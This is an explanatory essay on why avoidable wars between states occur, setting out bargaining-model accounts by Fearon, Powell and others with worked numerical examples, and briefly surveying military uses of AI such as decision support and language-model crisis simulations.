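# Why avoidable wars between states happen, and how military AI might change the causes

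## What makes a war avoidable, and what could prevent it

States go to war over things they also bargain about, such as territory, weapons programmes, resources and who governs a neighbouring country. War kills people, destroys cities and factories, and often reduces the value of whatever the two sides were fighting over. Both governments know this in advance, so in principle they could agree on something close to the war's probable outcome and avoid these losses. Often they do. The puzzle is why they sometimes fail to, even when their diplomats are talking and other countries are offering to help.

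In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) sorted explanations for war into three groups. Leaders may be irrational, they may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, or they may weigh the losses sensibly and still fail to settle. Fearon worked on the third group and found that most existing explanations did not show why such leaders could not reach a deal. The lack of a world government, for instance, leaves states free to fight, but it does not explain why a state would choose war when a less destructive deal is available. Similarly, a declining state may well fear a rising one, but the rising state has good reason to offer concessions while it is still weak enough to be attacked, so a full explanation has to identify what prevents a deal.

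Of the obstacles he examined, he accepted two as general causes of war. The first is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve (the cost it will bear rather than concede) and the other does not. It can lead to war because each side also has reason to bluff. The second is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Scholars who doubt that leaders are so rational add misperception and bureaucratic momentum. Misperception is a mistaken belief about an opponent's strength, intentions or likely response. Bureaucratic momentum is the influence of existing plans, routines and organisational interests on leaders' choices in a crisis.

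### Wanted and unwanted wars

Historians often divide wars into wanted and unwanted ones. In an unwanted war, no leader wanted to fight, but the crisis escalated beyond their control. The First World War is the usual example, though a disputed one. In a wanted war, the leaders weighed the costs and decided the gamble was worth taking. On the conventional view, only unwanted wars need much explaining, because if leaders on both sides chose to fight, there was presumably no deal that suited them both.

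Fearon thinks this is a mistake. If two governments each believe that what they could win, weighted by their chance of winning it, outweighs their losses from fighting, war looks worthwhile to both. But however the war divides what they are fighting over, both would have been better off agreeing to that division without fighting. Economists call such a war inefficient *ex post*, or after the fact. Since both governments can foresee the losses, there should also be settlements that both prefer to war *ex ante*, or before the fact. Theorists call the set of such settlements the bargaining range, and Fearon showed that one exists under fairly mild assumptions.

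"Wanted" describes a leader's attitude, which is weak evidence of whether a deal was possible. A leader who went to war eagerly might have accepted a decent offer a week earlier, and two governments that both dread a war may still have no workable way to avoid it.

A leader who likes gambling with the survival of the state may prefer war to any reasonable bargain, and Fearon names Hitler as a possible case. Rulers who stay in office or gain glory through a war while others die in it are probably more common. A settlement can then benefit the country but not the ruler who has to sign it. Fearon left such rulers out of his model, though he thought them very important in practice. Anyone who judges a war avoidable therefore has to specify whose preferences they are counting.

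### A test for avoidability

A war is avoidable if there was a settlement that both sides should have preferred to fighting, given what they could have known at the time, and a usable way to reach it. To apply this definition to a real war, one has to name the settlement, find out who knew of it, and identify the channel, inspector, mediator or guarantor that could have brought it about at the time.

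The existence of a settlement is a weak test of whether a war was avoidable, because if Fearon is right, nearly every war passes it. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, defined a missed opportunity as a situation with at least one alternative that the parties "preferred or would have preferred to nonagreement". "Would have preferred" lets in deals that nobody had thought of, and a historian with access to both sides' archives can usually think of one. Jentleson (1996), in *Preventive Diplomacy and Ethnic Conflict*, applied a stricter rule when he looked for missed chances in the wars of the early 1990s, that an argument of this kind must rest on what people could know and do at the time. This rule is hard to follow. *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem*, which like *Preventive Diplomacy* deals mostly with conflicts inside states, criticises many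 judgements in that field for hindsight bias and for ignoring the resources early action would have taken or what it would have put at risk elsewhere.

A strict test can considerably shorten the list of missed chances for peace. Elie Podeh, a Middle East scholar at the Hebrew University, examined Arab-Israeli peace initiatives between 1919 and 2008. He asked whether the leaders had legitimacy at home and were determined to pursue peace, how far the sides trusted each other, and whether a third party was involved. Eldar, in *The Myth of the Missed Opportunity in Israeli-Arab Peace*, reported that 20 of the 30 initiatives lacked the conditions for success. A review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) of Podeh's later book counts 28 cases and summarizes most of them as missed opportunities. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, which suggests that the result depends heavily on how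 strict the analyst's test is.

The 1904 war between Russia and Japan illustrates the test. Japan sent Russia a series of proposals over Korea and Manchuria in 1903, and by Fearon's account almost all historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. So a settlement was possible. The Russians saw no need for one because they thought their army would almost certainly win. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had about an even chance if it attacked at once. His estimate was better founded because Japan had superior intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own largely untested army.

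It is hard to see how anyone could have convinced Russia of Japan's strength before the war of 1904. Russia had no reason to believe a mere boast from Japan, and a full explanation would have revealed Japan's plan of attack. Britain understood Japan's strength better than the rest of Europe did, but it had recently become Japan's ally, so the Tsar's ministers would have had good reason to discount a British warning. The war is therefore a doubtful example of an avoidable one, even though talks were open, a settlement was possible, and neither government was eager to fight.

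Negotiations between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939 failed for a different reason. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad, and the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon judges that both sides clearly wished to avoid the war that followed. Both knew the terms on offer, but the Finns had no promise from Stalin that they could rely on. The war counts as avoidable only if some outside power was able and willing to guarantee such a promise in the autumn of 1939, when Germany, Britain and France were already at war.

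It is even harder to judge whether recent wars were avoidable, because the record is thin and people are still using it to argue their case. The United States and Iran held nuclear talks in 2025 and 2026, and war followed. In an analysis for USC Dornsife, a nonproliferation researcher who had worked on State Department nuclear diplomacy argues that the two sides' public red lines were incompatible and the talks were always likely to fail. Noll, in a Substack post that relies on another analyst's account, replies in effect that Iran's proposal was an opening bid. Iran had offered to dilute its uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency had said publicly that a deal was maybe possible. Noll's objection is fair, because negotiators have reason to overstate their red lines, which makes incompatible public positions weak evidence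 that no settlement was possible.

### The means of prevention

Governments and outsiders can use several tools to prevent a war, each suited to a particular problem. Jentleson uses the term "preventive diplomacy" only for action taken when mass violence is close but has not begun, and he includes threatening force and deploying troops among its instruments.

When neither side knows what the other would accept, direct talks may not be enough to prevent a war, because either side can bluff. Suppose state A would demand less whenever state B announced that it was ready to fight. B would then make the announcement whether or not it was true, and A, knowing this, would learn nothing from it. To be believed, B has to back its statement with an action that uses up resources or exposes it to loss, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or staking its reputation at home on standing firm.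 Some of these actions carry their own risk of war.

A mediator can sometimes do better than direct talks. Kydd (2010), in *Rationalist Approaches to Conflict Prevention and Resolution*, says that third parties can supply material incentives and can supply or filter information. Filtering matters because it can keep what each side says confidential. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani modelled a mediator who hears each side in private before recommending terms. They found that this mediator could do as well as an arbitrator, but that simple direct talks could not, because each side hears everything the other says.

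All of this depends on the parties believing the mediator. Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that a neutral mediator who cares only about peace has reason to tell each side that its opponent will fight, whether or not this is true, because the message produces concessions. A mediator with some sympathy for one side can be more convincing when urging that side to give way. But *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, which combines a formal model with statistics on actual disputes, finds that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. It also finds that mediation aimed at hidden information outperforms other kinds of intervention, including coercion. Mediators choose their disputes, though, so a good record may partly reflect easier cases.

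Inspections can reveal information about weapons that a state would otherwise hide. They also make promises more credible, because a state gains less from breaking an agreement if it expects inspectors to catch the breach early. They don't show how willing a state is to fight. A government that has broken no agreement may still refuse inspections, because what inspectors learn about its defences could help an attacker.

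Outside guarantees are meant to solve the commitment problem. Fearon illustrates this problem with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but neither can credibly promise not to shoot the other in the back. A sheriff would solve their problem. States have no sheriff, so a third state has to play that role, and its guarantee is only as credible as its willingness to fight. Without such a guarantee, a rising state can sometimes reassure its neighbours by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this.

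Demilitarised zones reduce the advantage of attacking first, because attacking troops must cross an empty strip, which gives the defender hours or days of warning. Hotlines, which are direct lines between leaders or military commands, reduce the risk that hasty decisions or accidents will lead to war. Such accidents include a stray aircraft or an exercise that looks like an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Hotlines let governments communicate faster, but don't give them more reason to believe each other.

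The remaining remedy, staged concessions, addresses plain distrust. Larson argues that states with compatible aims often fail to cooperate because policy-makers misread each other's motives and dismiss friendly signals. She recommends a series of small agreements that let each side test the other's good faith without risking much, or unilateral concessions as part of a consistent policy. But a concession can later hurt the state that made it, as *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation* shows in a formal model. A government that fears this offers too little to prove its good faith. Land is especially hard to concede because a strategic height, once handed over, strengthens the other side in every later dispute.

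### Preventive and pre-emptive war

The word "preventive" can be confusing here, because preventive diplomacy tries to stop a war, while a preventive war is one that a state starts now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later. A state starts a pre-emptive war because it thinks the other side is about to attack. Levy's *Preventive War* distinguishes the two kinds of war by what leaders want. Leaders who pre-empt do not want war but feel they have no choice, while those who start a preventive war do want it in the short term, because they expect worse terms or a worse war if they wait. Israel's strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 followed the preventive logic on a small scale, since each aimed at a capability that did not yet exist. Governments have a motive to describe preventive strikes as pre-emptive, because a strike against an imminent attack is much easier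 to defend in law and in public.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Warning time, a buffer zone or a quick telephone call can calm a government that fears an attack tomorrow, but they do little for one that fears its position in ten years. In Fearon's account, such a government fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it expects no attack, and only a believable limit on the rival's growth or future demands would help.

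Scholars disagree about how many wars are preventive. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive as one cause among several, and says he can think of no war for which that motive was enough by itself. States in decline often hold back from war. Britain did not fight the United States when America overtook it, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons.

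### Military uses of AI

Armed forces use AI, or are trying it out, for several jobs that could affect these causes. In intelligence analysis, software sorts satellite images, intercepted signals and other data and flags what looks important, which affects how much one state knows about another's forces. Decision-support systems analyse intelligence or recommend actions, while a person formally decides. How much that person decides in practice depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision on each one, so they can change both the speed of a clash and the number of soldiers a government must risk to start it. Large language models are AI systems trained on text that can analyse, advise and choose among described actions. A staff officer might use one to summarise reports,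 draft options or play the opponent in a war game, and its advice could then influence what a leader expects the other side to do.

### Kinds of evidence

Formal models can show exactly which assumptions lead to war, but not how often those assumptions hold. Fearon himself noted that if hidden military strength were a frequent cause of war, the archives should show leaders becoming less confident of winning when an opponent stood firm, but he knew of no clear instance.

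Case histories can show what leaders knew and said, but a claim that some step would have prevented a war is about events that never happened. Jentleson points out that the same is true of a claim that diplomacy succeeded, because it assumes that war was otherwise likely. Writers also tend to study wars and overlook crises that ended without war. Levy adds that most case studies of preventive war focus on the attacker and neglect what the rising state feared or offered.

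Datasets cover far more cases but measure them coarsely. The standard indicators of national power in the Correlates of War project, a large collection of data on wars and states, track things like armies, economies and populations. According to Levy, these indicators miss sudden jumps such as Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway, which alarmed Japan before 1904, or Iraq's nuclear programme. A statistical study could find little link between shifting power and war because its data omit the shifts that frightened people.

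Experiments let a researcher change one thing at a time, such as whether a mediator is present, but the participants are seldom heads of government and have very little at stake. Crisis simulations with language models are easy to repeat, but their results can change with the wording of the prompt or the version of the model, and the model may be reproducing histories and thrillers from its training text. Reports of military AI in actual use are the closest to real conditions but the hardest to check. They come mostly from armed forces, companies selling products and journalists with partial access, and readers can almost never tell from them what the same officers would have done without the AI.

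## What bargaining models say about the failure to settle

### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, both claim a province worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, and the winner takes the whole province. Each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 50. B prefers any settlement that gives it more than 30, which leaves A less than 70. So every division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both. This bargaining range is 20 wide because settling saves the two sides a total of 20, which they can divide between them.

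Fearon proved the general version. Write p for A's chance of winning, and a and b for A's and B's costs as fractions of the prize. The range of shares for A that both sides prefer to war runs from p − a to p + b. Making A stronger moves the range without narrowing it. With a 0.8 chance of winning, A would accept no less than 70 and could get up to 90. A lopsided balance of power therefore affects the terms of a deal, but doesn't by itself give the two sides a reason to fight. A more valuable prize does narrow the range, relative to what is at stake. If the province were worth 200 to each side and the war still cost each 10, A's share would have to be between 55 and 65 per cent, rather than between 50 and 70.

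The result depends on a few assumptions. There is some true probability that A would win, and both governments know this, even if they disagree about what it is. Two governments that are each sure of victory may see no acceptable deal, but they can't both be right, and rational governments would realise this. Neither leader likes to gamble, so each would accept half the prize for certain at least as readily as a coin toss for all of it. The sides can divide the prize as finely as they like, or make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. Finally, each state acts like a single person who bears the war's losses.

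### Hidden costs and risky demands

Now suppose A does not know what war would cost B. The cost might be 5, in which case B is "resolute" and expects 35 from fighting, or 25, in which case B is "reluctant" and expects only 15. A makes one demand, which B can accept or answer with war.

Only two demands make sense for A. A demand of 65 leaves B with 35, which is just enough to satisfy even the resolute B. A demand of 85 leaves B with 15, which satisfies only the reluctant B. Any demand in between provokes the resolute B and gets less than the reluctant B would concede.

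| A's demand | If B is reluctant | If B is resolute |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | B accepts, A gets 65 | B accepts, A gets 65 |
| 85 | B accepts, A gets 85 | B fights, A expects 50 |

Let q be the probability, in A's judgement, that B is reluctant. The demand of 85 is worth 85q + 50(1 − q) to A, which is more than 65 when q is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If A thinks the chances are even, it expects 67.5 from the risky demand, so it makes that demand, and half the time the result is war.

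In that war, the resolute B would have accepted a demand of 65, and A would have preferred 65 to the 50 it could expect from fighting. Both sides did worse by fighting than they would have by settling at 65, though A's demand was a sensible bet. Whether the war was avoidable depends on whether A had a usable way to find out if B was resolute.

A will run less risk if its own costs are higher. If war cost A 30 instead of 10, the risky demand would be worth making only when q was above 7/11, or about 64 per cent. Fearon let B's cost vary continuously and found that, if A's own costs are low enough, A's best demand always carries some risk of war. In the example, A and B agree that A would win six times in ten, but they still fight because A has misjudged how much B minds the cost. Fearon's result therefore corrects the historian Geoffrey Blainey's well-known claim that wars usually begin when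 two nations disagree about their relative strength.

Hidden military strength can have the same effect. If B has a secret weapon or a better plan than A realises, A will demand too much. In Fearon's account, two fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win, so they can disagree only if one knows something the other does not. He accepts that in practice analysts may reason differently about a complicated war even with the same information, but he classes that as a limit on rationality.

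### Why A does not believe B, and what costly signals add

B cannot convince A simply by announcing that war would cost it only 5, because the reluctant B would gain 20 by making the same claim if A believed it. Fearon showed that when B's statements do not themselves change either side's payoffs and A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

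A costly signal, such as mobilising troops, can convince state A that state B is willing to fight, but only if B would not want to send the same signal when it was reluctant to fight. Spending money alone is often not enough.

Suppose that A would not demand the most it could get from an opponent whose resolve it knew. If it believed B was resolute, it would demand 60 and leave B with 40. If it believed B was reluctant, it would demand 70 and leave B with 30. A reluctant B therefore gains 10 by passing for resolute. A resolute B gains only 5 by proving its resolve, because if A underestimated it, it would reject 30 and fight for an expected 35. B could not prove its resolve with an expensive parade, because the parade would have to cost at least 10 to deter a reluctant B from holding one too, and a resolute B would not spend that much to gain 5.

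Now suppose that B can mobilise its army, and that mobilising brings an even chance of war by accident or provocation. The resolute B expects 37.5 from mobilising, halfway between 40 and 35, which is better than the 35 it would get by fighting. The reluctant B expects 27.5, halfway between 40 and 15, which is worse than accepting 30. Only the resolute B mobilises, because it would lose less in a war, so A has good reason to believe the signal.

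This result weakens the hope that better communication will prevent wars. A sensible government may deliberately run a real risk of war to show that it would fight, and Fearon notes that this signal can increase the overall danger. If A was going to make a cautious demand that either kind of B would accept, mobilisation adds a chance of war to a dispute that would otherwise have ended peacefully. Private mediation of the kind that Hörner and colleagues modelled is attractive partly because nobody has to mobilise.

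Sometimes a government goes to war to send a signal. It may fight one opponent to impress others, and Fearon mentions that some scholars explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. A small nation may fight a hopeless war against a large one to show that it is hard to subdue, as the Finns and the Chechens perhaps did. A rising state may look for a war to show that it is stronger than others think. In such cases, a fair division of the thing in dispute leaves out the reputation that the government is also fighting for.

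### What hidden information leaves unexplained

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argued that theorists had come to rely too heavily on hidden information to explain war. One of his objections is that it explains long wars poorly. Two sides that fight because they misjudge each other should be able to settle once the fighting has corrected their mistakes, and after several years of war they usually know each other well. This objection is stronger for civil wars than for wars between states, most of which are short. Of the 78 interstate wars between 1816 and 1985 that Powell cites, only 13 lasted three years or more.

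His other objection is that, in the standard models, a state that learns what concessions would keep the peace always prefers making them to fighting. Britain did not behave this way in 1939. When Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in March, British leaders became more certain of what he wanted and more determined not to give it to him. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote to the prime minister that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

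Powell accepts that uncertainty affected the timing of the war. Hitler ordered an attack on Poland for 26 August 1939, then cancelled it within hours when he learned that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. Just before he invaded, he apparently still expected Britain and France to stay out. But by the summer of 1940 Britain had plainly refused to make peace, and he attacked it anyway. This makes it hard to believe that better information alone would have kept Britain and Germany at peace for long.

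### Shifting power

Commitment problems can cause war even when neither state has private information. For example, a declining state and a rising state might have a prize of 100 to share this year and another 100 to share next year. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.2 next year. A war this year would decide who gets both prizes and reduce each side's total by 10.

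War now gives the declining state 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 and the rising state 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. Together they get 180, whereas peace would give them 200, so there are deals that both prefer to war. For example, the declining state could take all of this year's prize and 60 of next year's, which would give it 160 and leave the rising state with 40.

But next year the rising state can expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from fighting, so it will not settle for 40. That leaves the declining state at most 30 next year, whatever the other side has promised. Even if the declining state gets all 100 this year, peace gives it at most 130, which is less than the 150 it expects from war, so it attacks. The rising state would sign the deal today and might mean to keep it, but it cannot stop its future government from using its new strength.

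If the declining state's chance fell only to 0.5, the rising state would expect 40 from a war next year. That would leave up to 60 for the declining state, bringing its total from peace to as much as 160. A deal is therefore possible but not certain, because the declining state needs at least 50 next year to choose peace. If the rising state can dictate terms then, it will offer only slightly more than the 40 its rival could get by fighting. Peace would then be worth about 140 to the declining state, less than the 150 it needs, so it would attack now. It could avoid this by committing now to fight next year over any offer below 50, but the commitment would not be credible, because next year it would rather accept the offer than fight. Fearon pointed out this second commitment problem, in which the declining state is the one that cannot commit itself.

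Powell found a general condition for this kind of breakdown:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ and M₂ are what the rising state and the declining state could each secure by fighting, t is the present period, and t+1 is the next. B now stands for the present value of all present and future benefits to be shared, rather than for a state. The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 that marks down benefits arriving one period later, so patient states have a δ close to 1. The left side is how much the rising state's prospects from war improve in one period, and the right side is what the two states save by keeping the peace. War follows when the left side is greater.

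In the example, with no discounting, war occurs because the rising state's prospects improve from 30 to 70, a gain of 40, while peace saves only 20. If the declining state's chance falls only to 0.5, the gain is 10, which is less than peace saves, so the condition for war does not hold. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size, because the same total change in power, spread over enough years, might never be too large in any one year for the sides to compensate each other.

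Fearon's earlier model gave a similar condition for states that expect to deal with each other indefinitely. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from p₁ to p₂ and then stays there, the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)², where b is its one-time loss from fighting. For very patient states the right side is close to zero, because a one-time loss matters little over an endless future, so even a small shift in power can cause a war. Powell assumed instead that war permanently destroys a fraction of what the states are dividing. If it destroys a fifth, even very patient states fight only when the shift is greater than 25 percentage points. How dangerous a rising power looks therefore depends a good deal on whether one assumes that war damage is a one-time loss or a permanent one.

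### Striking first and conceding ground

A first-strike advantage can remove a deal that both sides would otherwise keep. In the example of A and B, A's chance of winning is 0.6 and war costs each side 10. If attacking first adds 5 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning, A can get 55 by attacking and B can get 35. A then needs at least 55 from a settlement, and B will let A have at most 65, so the range of settlements both would keep shrinks from 50–70 to 55–65. If attacking first adds 15 points, A needs at least 65 but B will let it have at most 55, so no settlement satisfies both.

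Both sides would still prefer many settlements to a war in which neither had the advantage of surprise. But none of these settlements would last, because one side or the other would always do better by attacking. This happens when A's chance of winning if it strikes first exceeds its chance if it strikes second by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the prize. Repeated dealings don't help, since a state destroyed in a surprise attack cannot retaliate in the next round.

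Fearon doubted that this logic often causes war by itself. States live at peace for decades with the same weapons, which would be impossible if attacking were always the better choice. He thought it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the range and so makes every other problem harder to solve. He also warned that people use "offensive advantage" to mean several things. If attackers merely suffer smaller losses than defenders, the range narrows but there is no commitment problem. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, cautious states may become less willing to fight.

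A concession can also shift power when the thing in dispute is a source of strength. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. In a 1996 model by Fearon, which Powell reports, the states never fight as long as small pieces of territory bring only small changes in military strength. Each concession leads to a bigger demand, but the weaker side keeps giving up territory because it finds each loss no worse than war.

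The danger comes from territory such as a mountain pass, where one small transfer greatly changes the odds of winning a war. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size in those odds can lead patient states to fight. Powell found that this depends on how one counts the losses from war and on who sets the terms. If war permanently destroys a fifth of the benefits and the state being asked for land can dictate terms, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points to lead to war, and few hills or rivers would shift the odds that much. For negotiators, this suggests dividing a transfer into small steps where the terrain allows it, and otherwise finding an outside guarantee.

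Powell argued that these are all versions of one problem. A state that holds back from attacking makes its opponent stronger later, and the opponent cannot credibly promise not to use that strength. If the state talks when it could attack, it shifts power to its opponent by giving it the chance to attack first. If it hands over a strategic pass, power shifts in the same direction, but more slowly.

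### How fighting could solve the problem

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) objected in *The Armed Peace* that if a broken promise starts a war, the theory clearly explains how the war ends only when one side destroys the other. By their count, 67 of 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended short of total military victory. In those wars, both sides made peace while they could still have fought on, so if they could not trust each other before the war, something must have changed during it.

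Their own model treats war as a series of battles, with a chance to bargain before each one. Because both sides want to settle early, neither can convincingly threaten to answer a surprise attack with a long war, and this tempts each to attack. Fighting uses up resources, so there is less to gain from continuing, and the threats that keep the peace eventually become believable. In the model, a large shift in power is necessary for war but not enough to cause it, and a war can end up costing more than the whole prize was worth. The model has an advantage over other formal accounts of commitment problems because it explains peace as well as war, but it relies on rather special assumptions about what soldiers and governments can do between battles.

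Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, made the more basic objection that any conditions a theory gives as causes of war must also exist between many states that do not fight. Otherwise governments would recognise the dangerous cases and adjust their demands. He concluded that a rationalist explanation always needs some uncertainty. The worked example of the declining state is a logical counterexample to this conclusion, since both sides know everything and still fight. The objection is stronger as a point about evidence. Fearon conceded that private information and the lack of a world government are always present, and said that the explanation has to come from things that vary, such as how fast power is shifting and how much war would cost.

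### Prizes that states cannot divide

Some things seem impossible to share, such as a throne or a holy site. If A and B can only have all or nothing, no available outcome falls in the range from 50 to 70. Fearon accepted this as a logically possible cause of war but thought it a weak one, because states can usually link one issue to another or pay each other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. States could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done with building contracts.

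The immediate quarrel before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was over which prince should become king of Spain. It is hard to imagine the two candidates drawing lots for the throne, and Fearon remarks that it doubtless occurred to nobody to let them alternate. Such a scheme would have offended so many conventions that no government could have accepted it. The compromise was therefore ruled out by convention and domestic politics, not because a throne is inherently impossible to share.

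Powell took the argument further by pointing out that war is itself a kind of lottery, and a wasteful one. If A and B agreed to draw lots, with A getting the province six times in ten, A could expect 60 and B could expect 40. Both would do better than the 50 and 30 they expect from war, so a deal is possible even when the prize cannot be divided. But whichever state lost the draw would get nothing by honouring the result, while by fighting A could expect 50 and B could expect 30. Each would therefore accept the draw beforehand but break the agreement if it lost. Powell compares this with a contract dispute, where arbitration saves both parties the expense of a trial only if it is binding.

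Powell cites other scholars who believe that indivisible territory and sacred places matter a great deal in real conflicts. His reply is compatible with that view, and states may well bargain harder over Jerusalem than over a fishing ground. But if he is right, someone trying to prevent such a war should spend less effort looking for a clever division and more on finding a way to make the loser accept the result.

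### Shifts in power that states choose

In the examples so far, one state grows stronger without choosing to. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come instead from military investments, which governments choose to make. This changes the prediction when a rival can see the investment perfectly. The rival can threaten to attack before the new weapons are ready, so the first state does not build them, and peace holds.

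The earlier figures show why. Suppose the weaker state will stay weak unless it builds a new weapon, and the stronger state gets 80 of each year's prize while it does. The weaker state then gets 20 a year, or 40 over two years. If it starts building openly, the stronger state attacks and the weaker state can expect only 30, so it does better not to build the weapon.

If the weaker state can build the weapon in secret, it may be tempted to, because next year it could fight for an expected 70. Its rival has to guess whether it is building. If it is not, peace gives the rival 160 over two years. If it is, the rival gets 80 this year and at most 30 next year, for a total of at most 110. War now is worth 150 to the rival, so the rival does better to attack if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the weapon is on its way. It may therefore attack when the weaker state has built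 nothing. Debs and Monteiro conclude more generally that a state may strike preventively without conclusive evidence.

This account combines the two main causes of war, because the power shift makes promises worthless but whether anyone fights over it depends on hidden information. Inspections are therefore much more useful here than against ordinary economic growth, which everyone can see and inspectors cannot stop. The account does not cover every large shift, however. A state may become stronger mainly through growth in industry and population, and the threat of attack will not easily persuade it to stay poor.

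A declining state may also be unsure whether its rival has hostile aims. In the *Hedging for Better Bets* model, it can find out through limited containment, short of war. Containment reduces what a hostile rival can gain by pretending to be friendly, so cooperative behaviour becomes better evidence of good intentions. This evidence can persuade the declining state not to attack, even when the shift in power is large. In this model, preventive war occurs only when the declining state already knows that its rival's aims are incompatible with its own.

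In the models of Fearon and Powell, a rising state should want to keep the peace, since it will be stronger if it waits. Yet *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) counts Germany and Japan, which both went to war in the Second World War, as weak states that were rising. A defender of the standard account could reply that both governments expected their rise to end soon, and so had the same reason to fight as a declining state. But the basic model cannot explain why they expected this.

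### The cost of an armed peace

The bargaining range exists only if war wastes more than peace does, and an armed peace also wastes resources. Suppose two states have 100 a year to share, and each has to spend 10 a year on arms to keep the other from attacking, which leaves 80. A war would permanently reduce the 100 to 85, but the winner could then disband its army and enjoy all 85. If both states care enough about the future to ignore the war years, no division of the 80 can give each of them what it expects from a fight over the 85.

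Powell treats this as a separate route to war, since it needs no shift in power. He found an example of the reasoning in a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment. The United States never started that war, which suggests that the cost of arming seldom leads a state to start a war on that scale.

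Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, gives the idea a larger role. He counts arms spending as one of several costs of peace, along with sanctions that outsiders impose until a dispute ends and tribute that one side extracts from the other. He attributes the Iraq War of 2003 to the cost of arming, the conflicts inside Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 to sanctions, and the American War of Independence to tribute. He also cites work by Slantchev in which a state borrows to arm, and the burden of repaying the debt in peacetime can lead to war.

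One objection is that the two states could agree to disarm and save the money, and Coe largely accepts it. He attributes arms races, sanctions and wars alike to promises that states cannot trust and information that they hide, and thinks states choose war when it is the least bad of these options. The cost of an armed peace therefore supplements those two explanations, by helping to explain why mistrust that had produced only an arms race for years should one day produce a war. It also gives arms control a second purpose, because a treaty that lets both sides spend less makes peace worth more to them, even if it doesn't change the balance between them.

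### Leaders who gain from war

The models so far assume that whoever decides on war also bears its costs, but a ruler may not. If A's ruler ignores the war's cost of 10 because other people will bear it, he needs at least 60 from a settlement, where his country would accept 50. B will still let A have up to 70, so the range of possible deals narrows to between 60 and 70. If B's ruler ignored the costs as well, both would still accept a settlement that gave A exactly 60. Indifference to other people's losses makes war more likely, but to rule out every deal, a ruler must also get something from war that a settlement would not give him.

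Staying in power is the usual candidate, and Powell built a model around it. In a numerical version, war destroys 20 of the prize of 100, and A again wins with probability 0.6. A as a whole can expect 48 from war and B can expect 32, so both countries should prefer any settlement that gives A between 48 and 68. But two factions compete to govern A. The ruling faction keeps 80 per cent of what the country gets and has to give the other faction 20 per cent to keep it from rebelling. The ruling faction has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power if A settles, and a 90 per cent chance if A fights and wins.

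The ruling faction can expect half of whatever A gets from a settlement, since it is equally likely to end up with 80 or 20 per cent of it. If A wins a war, the faction can expect 74 per cent of the 80 that survives the war, which comes to about 35.5 after allowing for the chance of defeat. It will therefore accept a settlement only if A gets at least 71, but B will not go above 68. The talks fail, even though both countries would do better than war under any deal that gives A between 48 and 68. If war did not affect the faction's hold on power, the faction would accept anything above 48, just as the country would.

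The ruling faction's opponents at home would also gain from a settlement, and could in principle persuade it to make peace by promising to share the benefits if they took over. But once in power they would have no reason to keep the promise. Powell therefore treats this as a commitment problem between factions inside one state. An outsider who offers that state better terms or more reliable information about its enemy may not solve this problem, because the ruler lacks a believable promise from his opponents at home about what will happen to him if he makes peace.

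## Misjudgement by leaders and momentum in organisations

The models described so far treat each state as a single decision-maker who draws sensible conclusions from the evidence. Real governments are made up of people who make mistakes, disagree and work in departments with their own routines. Theories that take this into account are meant to explain how states can miss a settlement that a well-informed and united government would have accepted.

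### Mutual optimism

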